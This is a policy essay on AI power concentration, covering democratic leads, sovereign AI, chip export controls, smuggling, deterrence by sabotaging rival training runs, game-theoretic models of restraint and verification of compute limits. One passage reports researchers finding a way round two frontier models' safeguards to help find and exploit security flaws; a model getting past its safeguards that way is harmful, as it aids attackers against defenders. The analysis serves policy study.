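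Anthropic replies that a lead over China would give developers time to be cautious. That works only if the leading companies use the time that way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other if every Chinese developer closed, so a lead over China removes only one source of competitive pressure. A longer lead also looks difficult to achieve, since the best Chinese models are still only months behind, as they are in the scenario Anthropic wants to avoid.

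The other danger is that a democracy might abuse its lead. Mowshowitz writes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objects to his giving the US military more power. Amodei says a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's target is a lead of up to two years, which is not much shorter, so a lead long enough to keep democracies safe might also let one of them dominate everyone else.

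Amodei takes abuse by democracies seriously. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and warns that existing law may not be enough. He argues that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could now search the recordings for signs of disloyalty. He also wants to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, and to give people facing government action access to AI as good as the government's.

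These limits would make a democratic lead much safer, but the strategy doesn't guarantee that they would be in place before the lead is. Chip controls and military contracts already exist, while most of the limits are still proposals. The government that would have to accept the limits would also benefit from the lead. Catch and Revoke, the American programme aimed at foreign students, shows that an elected government can use AI surveillance against its critics.

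### Why middle powers want sovereign AI

Countries that can't compete for the lead still have to decide whose AI to rely on. Amodei proposes a coalition in which democracies share chips and the benefits of AI with one another and deny chips to outsiders. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Members would still depend on a few American companies and on the US government, whose order led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5.

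"Sovereign AI" is a loose term for AI that a country can run under its own control. Governments want it to protect sensitive data, support their own languages and industries, and avoid being cut off by foreign suppliers. South Korea has sponsored several domestic teams to build models. Swiss universities published Apertus, a model with open weights and training data. The United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state, has developed its own Falcon models and is building very large data centres with American partners. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has promoted the idea.

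How much independence a country gains depends on what it controls. A government that rents a foreign model on foreign servers can lose access to both at once. If the servers are in its own territory, its courts and police have more power over them, but the supplier may still be able to withdraw the model. Downloading the weights removes that risk, but the country still needs foreign chips and, unless it can train its own models, a foreign developer for the next version. Apertus itself was trained on a Swiss supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

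Sovereign AI therefore spreads control over how existing models are used more than control over frontier development. A ministry that replaces an American service with a downloaded Chinese model has mostly changed suppliers, though the new one is less able to cut it off. Using several suppliers would also help, because a threat from any one would matter less. South Korea's teams could give the country more independence than a download would, because their members learn how to build the next model.

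None of this necessarily gives citizens more power. A national data centre could protect them from foreign surveillance if an independent court supervised it. Under an unchecked ruler, it could remove one of the last outside limits on repression, because no foreign company could see how the police used it or refuse to serve them.

### If any small group could cause a catastrophe

Near-universal access would make it hardest for one state to monopolise AI, but it might create a different argument for concentrated power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove all the materials, and if they kept the method secret, other scientists would rediscover it. Among billions of people, a few would use it. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb needs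 several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

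Bostrom argues that if small groups could easily cause catastrophic harm, police would have to stop them before they acted. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because any country that refused could shelter a group that destroyed the others. Strong global institutions could enforce participation, and in theory a single dominant superpower could too.

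Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even then, a system for detecting plotters would have to be extremely accurate. If there were 1,000 plotters among eight billion people and the system caught them all, no more than 100,000 innocent people could be jailed, or about one in 80,000. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would produce 80 million false alarms.

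Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but identifies what a general defence would require. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the proposal but accepts that Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for surveillance, not a conclusive one. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

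Another essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. If few people want a catastrophe, the risk is lower but not gone, because a weapon that is easy enough to use needs only one willing person. The second point weakens the case for surveillance more, because a society that could avoid inventing such a weapon would not have to watch everyone. It would still need a way to get researchers and governments to hold back.

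A further, practical objection is that the surveillance system would depend on the officials who ran it, and they would have the best opportunity to misuse it. If it treated millions of people unjustly, it might also make more of them willing to destroy civilisation. Bostrom concedes that stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflicts between states, which have fought their bloodiest wars when they were best able to tax and conscript their populations. Amodei sees a similar danger in responding to biological threats. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that overreacting to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

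Narrower controls might avoid that choice for particular weapons. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that people wouldn't need their own machines. Authorities would then have to watch the orders for one dangerous ingredient instead of every person who might want it. This works only if the weapon requires such an ingredient and there are few enough suppliers to monitor.

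## Controlling chips, computing power and access to models

Very few companies can make the chips behind advanced AI. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML's engineers, so it's hard to smuggle one and harder to keep it running.

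American law applies to many foreign suppliers because they use American software, designs or parts. A Taiwanese factory, for example, may need an American licence to ship a chip to China. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories therefore make AI chips on older machines, which takes more steps and leaves more of the chips defective.

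### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips put them just outside the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with limits that depended mainly on a chip's speed.

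The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2023 rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some slower ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended controls to more chip-making equipment, and the government also restricted the fast memory that AI chips use.

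These measures mainly targeted China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to most of the world. This "AI Diffusion Rule" favoured a few close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, according to the legal news service JD Supra. In some transactions, buyers there had to promise not to pass on the chips, or rent them out, to customers elsewhere. Many other countries faced limits on quantity, with an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

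The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. It didn't cover published weights.

American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of each product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

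### The rule of 19 November 2026

While the government argued over sales, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, as long as someone else owned the chips and they stayed there.

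The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this freedom for large customers. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The owner of a data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

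The rule sets the limit at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model that was impressive two years ago, but far from enough to train a frontier model.

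Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from dividing a large training run among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked. Unconnected data centres appear to count separately. This gap matters little for training, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a company running many copies of a finished model can spread them over as many sites as it likes.

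The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Chip factories face tighter checks on the designers they work for, which should make it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad.

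The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Companies never had to follow that control, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it leaves the United States without a general licensing system designed for weights. The repeal comes a month after attackers used open-weight models against Korean banks.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau usually writes its own rules. Companies and others have until 19 January 2027 to comment, so the details could still change.

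### The first weeks

Before the rule took effect, Nvidia had already tightened its own policy by requiring its partners to rent at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The market reacted to the rule within days. Some sellers refused to supply anyone who rented to Chinese companies at all, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came up for resale, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month.

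One would expect lower rents if the rule had cut off a large group of customers. But lower rents could also help everyone else, including smaller governments that want cheap computing power and aren't under an arms embargo.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. China can also restrict supplies that others need, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in motors, weapons and chip-making machines. After Beijing announced sweeping limits on rare earths in October 2025, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which the United States suspended one of its own export rules for a year.

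### Smuggled chips

A control on sales works only if buyers can't get the same chips illegally. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, estimated that enough restricted Nvidia chips had reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for 750,000 to a million chips.

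Customs records provide part of the evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Taiwan records where goods go first and China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as a shipment from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for an ordinary server and about right for one with eight advanced AI chips.

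Nanos and colleagues trace at least $11 billion of trade in 2026 this way. At $400,000 a server, that would buy about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, less than a third of their total. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Some of the expensive servers might be legal, because the government could license certain chips for China from January 2026. The customs figures are good evidence that large numbers of AI servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence for the full 1.5 gigawatts.

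### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The Commerce and Justice departments have said they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

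In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with her. The board reinstated him on 23 November, about a week and a half later. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) lists investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, California's attorney general and Nvidia's own board, among others. The New York Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with an official of China's main spy agency. Beijing has rejected the allegations, and President Trump and other American officials have doubted that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

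Jensen Huang has acknowledged that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. He says the company didn't know, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. He also denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had checked the company or why it had stopped selling to it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators from both parties pressing him again at a public hearing on 3 December.

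It isn't established how many chips went to China through Megaspeed or what anyone at Nvidia knew. But the case exposes a weak point in export controls, because the government relies on sellers to investigate customers they want to sell to. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs, but it is hard to prove what a seller noticed. To address this, the November rule requires chip exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers.

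### When access itself became an export

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two finished models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards, and that this could let users find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them.

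Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including some that defend critical infrastructure. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

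The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. Treating access as an export also contradicted the bureau's published opinions on remote software, which also let Chinese companies rent chips. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order, leaving the legal questions largely unresolved.

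The order did show, though, that access can be cut off effectively. One letter to one company removed two of the world's most capable models from every user. But it was also very blunt, because defenders lost access along with attackers, and Americans along with foreigners. A company that had checked its users' identities in advance could restrict access more precisely, as the exemption for trusted partners shows. But identity checks would exclude some legitimate users, including dissidents who can't safely give their names.

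### Why published weights differ

The same letter would achieve very little against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded. An American export order also wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer's release.

American law makes it hard to control weights even before an American developer publishes them. Export regulations generally exclude published technology and software, partly to protect open research. The Constitution may also limit new rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about restrictions on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, though the government can still regulate it for a strong enough reason. It is less clear whether weights are protected, because people can't read billions of numbers as they can read code, so a court might see them more as a working machine than as an expression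 of ideas.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious chokepoint, because developers need them to build a model and users need them to run it at scale. Chip controls can therefore delay a model's release or limit how widely people use it, but they can't withdraw a model that has already been released.

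### Delaying a rival's frontier models

Whether chip controls succeed depends on their aim, which is most often to delay China's best models. The hardware gap between China and the United States is very large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

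Controls probably explain much of this gap, although American companies have also spent far more on data centres. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Black-market prices also suggest that the chips are scarce in China. By early November 2026, a rack of B300s cost as much as $2.8 million there, according to Downing.

The controls have affected Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. Distillation, better methods, and smuggled and rented chips help to close the gap. A large hardware advantage has therefore not produced a large lead in models. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips.

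Critics of the controls also argue that they push China to build its own industry. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and a company that can't count on Nvidia has a strong reason to help Huawei improve. This effect is real but easy to exaggerate, because Beijing was already subsidising domestic chips heavily years before October 2022. How quickly Huawei can increase production without ASML's best machines matters more. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that it's still far from replacing the chips that the controls keep out.

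### Limiting how many copies run

A second aim is to limit how much work a rival's AI can do. That depends more on how many chips the rival has than on whether it has the newest model, so chip controls suit this aim better.

Smuggling directly increases China's share of computing power. According to Epoch AI, China has about 10% of the compute installed since 2022. If a third of that is smuggled, stopping all smuggling would have cut China's share to less than 7% and raised America's advantage from about seven to one to about eleven to one. The 10% doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is why the November rule could matter even if it doesn't delay any new models.

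The United States has not restricted all of this capacity. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses which posts a social media user sees, which the government doesn't consider the same kind of national security threat. But a Chinese platform can use this software for social control, by promoting official messages and hiding criticism.

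### Preventing repression

Chip controls do least to stop a government from repressing its own people. The November rule isn't designed to prevent such repression. It lists the dangers it is meant to reduce, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but doesn't mention domestic surveillance.

Police systems need very little computing power compared with frontier AI. A widely used type of face-recognition program performs about 24 billion operations to turn one face into a string of numbers. At 1% of its rated speed, one H100 could convert the 1.7 million faces that London's police scanned in the first four months of 2026 in about half an hour. Finding the faces in live video takes more computing power, but cheap chips, often inside the cameras, can do it. Xinjiang's platform seems to have needed even less computing power for much of its work, because simple rules generated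 many of its alerts.

Censorship with language models needs more chips. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its service used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips to process about 266 billion tokens of new text and generate 168 billion each day. At that rate, processing the 1.5 trillion tokens that a billion people might send each day would take about 10,000 chips, and a country of 50 million people would need about 500. The true numbers are probably lower, because a model used for censorship writes a short label for each message instead of a long answer.

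| Task or limit | Chips of roughly H100 speed |
|---|---|
| Converting four months of London's face scans | One, for about half an hour |
| Reading every message in a country of 50 million | About 500 |
| Limit on renting in the November 2026 rule | About 760 |
| Reading every message from a billion people | About 10,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 100,000 or more |

China can easily find 10,000 chips. In 2025 a senior American export official told Congress that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips that year, which other analysts considered much too low. A shortage might force the security ministry to compete with companies for chips, but an authoritarian government can give its police priority. Smaller authoritarian states would need so few chips that those not under an American arms embargo, such as Egypt and Uganda, could buy or rent them legally.

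Stopping repression would require controls on particular buyers and products. In October 2019, the United States barred American companies from supplying 28 Chinese organisations without a licence because of abuses in Xinjiang. The 28 included police bureaus in the region, Hikvision, and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Yitu. The restrictions made some American parts harder to get, but Hikvision is still one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. It mostly needs ordinary electronics, which many countries produce, so a ban would need far more countries to take part than a ban on the newest AI chips.

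## Why coordinated restraint is argued to be impossible

Unlike export controls, which some countries impose on others, coordinated restraint would require countries to limit themselves, and several influential writers argue that they won't.

### Incentives and the nature of the technology

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that too many people gain from building AI for anyone to stop it. Governments compete for military and economic strength, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers work in a culture of open publication. A SuperSummary study guide to the book also lists national pride, ego and the hope of solving global problems as motives.

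Suleyman and Bhaskar also describe four features that make AI hard to contain. It has so many uses that a ban on harmful uses could easily block useful ones. It improves faster than governments can write rules. It lets a small group harm a much larger opponent, and it increasingly acts without human direction. They think moratoriums are unlikely because states and companies won't "unilaterally" give up such power.

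The incentives explain why no state wants to stop first, but a state that would never stop alone might stop if its rival did too. Suleyman and Bhaskar also warn that societies that stop developing technology tend to collapse. That is a reason not to halt technology in general, but a limit on the largest AI models would not affect most technology.

The book excerpt *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) lists questions for judging how easily a technology can be contained. Containment is harder if the technology is general-purpose, consists more of information than of physical objects, quickly gets cheaper or gives states a large strategic advantage. It is easier if safe alternatives exist or if production depends on scarce materials and skills. By these criteria, training a frontier model is much easier to contain than a published model, because training depends on scarce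 chips.

A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly says that Suleyman's book overstates the threat and proposes measures that he himself admits are unrealistic. Another, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that historians of technology would find the book's image of technology as a wave simplistic. The image hides the fact that a technology spreads because people sell, publish or copy it, and that governments can sometimes stop them.

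### *Superintelligence Strategy* and deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against voluntary pauses. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the US military. They consider a plan in which the major powers would pause if tests found that a model had a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking. They expect it to fail because armed forces want these abilities. They argue that even with a treaty, neither side could check whether the other was working in secret, so each would suspect the other and carry on.

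They also reject an American project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) before anyone else. They argue that China would try to stop the project rather than wait for the United States to dominate China or lose control of the system.

The alternative Hendrycks and colleagues propose relies on that reaction. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage would start with espionage. It could then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage the training run, before moving on to attacks on the data centre's power or cooling and finally to missile strikes. They argue that a developer couldn't prevent this, because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five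 times as long.

They think this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, but there is little evidence that it restrains anyone. Leading companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged their largest training runs. An attacker would also have to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one, which is the same problem that made a treaty seem unworkable, and a mistake could start a war.

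*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against restraint based on promises, but not against all restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. They reject fatalism and suggest that rivals might eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

### Political obstacles

In a 2026 analysis, Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" under current conditions, for four reasons:

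- The United States prefers to shield its AI companies from regulation, and China can't accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes.
- International institutions can't enforce rules on powerful states, and the United Nations often has to settle for whatever every member will accept.
- Companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major AI companies spend in a week.
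- Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they might not agree on how dangerous a model is or whether someone has broken a rule.

These are serious obstacles to a worldwide treaty, but some matter less for a narrow deal between two governments. The United States and China wouldn't need the United Nations to enforce it. A government can also sometimes constrain a company that has more expertise, as when an American order led Anthropic to shut off two of its best models in June 2026. China's objection to sharing weights rules out some inspections but not a count of chips. Chatham House itself expects that a crisis might make cooperation possible by making the consequences of inaction worse.

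### Two games

Game theory makes clear what each argument assumes governments want. Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, each prefers restraint if the other restrains too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag, but could each leave to catch a hare alone.

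The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other restrains (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both restrain (R) | 3 | 4 |
| Both race (P) | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains while the other races (S) | 0 | 0 |

If the countries play the prisoner's dilemma only once, trust doesn't help. A country that is certain its rival will show restraint still gains by racing, because it gets 5 if it races and 3 if it also shows restraint.

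In the stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. If that probability is p, the expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. Trust is harder to sustain among more countries. If any one of five others can spoil the agreement and they choose independently, each must be about 92% likely to restrain for restraint to be the better choice.

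The game-theoretic model that fits AI depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the winner of an AI race will dominate the world faces something like a prisoner's dilemma, while one who agrees with Tegmark that only the machines would win has little reason to cheat on an agreement to hold back. The two sides may also hold different beliefs, and neither can easily know what the other believes.

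The threat of sabotage can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If sabotage would leave a cheater with nothing in more than 40% of cases, the average payoff from cheating would fall from 5 to below 3. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could support restraint in this way without either side trusting the other's goodwill.

### When restraint can last

Rivals also decide repeatedly whether to keep an agreement. If one country cheats this year, the other may stop holding back next year, and fear of that can keep both to the agreement.

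Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a leader gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose that a cheater receives T for L periods, until its rival finds out, and that both then race forever and receive P. The total values are:

restraint = R / (1 − δ)

cheating = [T × (1 − δᴸ) + P × δᴸ] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T × (1 − δᴸ) + P × δᴸ, which rearranges to:

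δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rival discovers cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.79 if discovery takes three periods and to 0.94 if it takes twelve. If each period is a year and a leader's δ is 0.8, restraint can last when the rival discovers cheating within three years, but not when discovery takes four. Faster detection can therefore make up for leaders' impatience.

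Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two countries that expect each other to race can keep racing even if both are patient. The formula also doesn't account for the risk that a country will mistake an innocent project for cheating, which could end a good agreement.

### Decisive leads and irreversible releases

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the cheater can still be hurt. Suppose a country secretly built AI that could disable its rival's weapons and computers. The cheater's payoff after discovery would then be higher than the ordinary racing payoff of 1. If it were 2, the right-hand side of the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If it were 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint, the right-hand side would be 1, and no leader who gave the future even slightly less weight than the present would keep the agreement.

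This is a better reason for pessimism than the number of actors, because it applies even when there are only two. But it depends on how quickly a lead becomes decisive. The publicly known leads of recent years have lasted only months and haven't let one country dominate the other. If AI sharply accelerated its own development, a lead of a few months might be enough to do so, and inspectors would have to detect cheating within weeks.

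A rival normally punishes cheating by ending its own restraint, but if the cheater has published a dangerous model's weights, everyone already has the model, and ending restraint on it does the cheater no further harm. Governments could still threaten a developer with fines or the loss of its chip supply. These penalties might deter a release but couldn't reverse it, and they wouldn't deter a thief who posted the weights anonymously. A single developer who wrongly thinks publication is safe would be enough to make the model available to everyone, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

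### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when developers race without an agreement. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

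A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that ability matters more than skimping on safety. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own safety level alone.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is:

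risk = 1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2 and e is 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

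More teams usually make disaster more likely, but adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, moving from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the table's case of five teams that know nobody's ability, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

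The result on information does not settle whether verification would help, because the model contains no agreement to verify. Inspectors would reveal how far each side had got, which can make a team hurry if its rival is close behind. But they could also show that the rival had stopped, which could let the team slow down. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust and that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

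When all abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This result supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead would allow more caution, as long as the lead is over every rival. The model assumes that the first success ends the race and that teams know how much risk they are taking. It is better for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk of disaster than for estimating that risk.

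### Checking training runs

Verifying a limit on training would depend mainly on chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors would have to stop declared data centres from breaking the rules, track new chips from factory to data centre, and find hidden data centres.

They consider the first two tasks technically feasible. Inspectors can watch declared chips and, as a last resort, cut off their power, and only a few companies make the parts that new chips need. Finding hidden data centres is harder. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

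The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government could also hide a larger one. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

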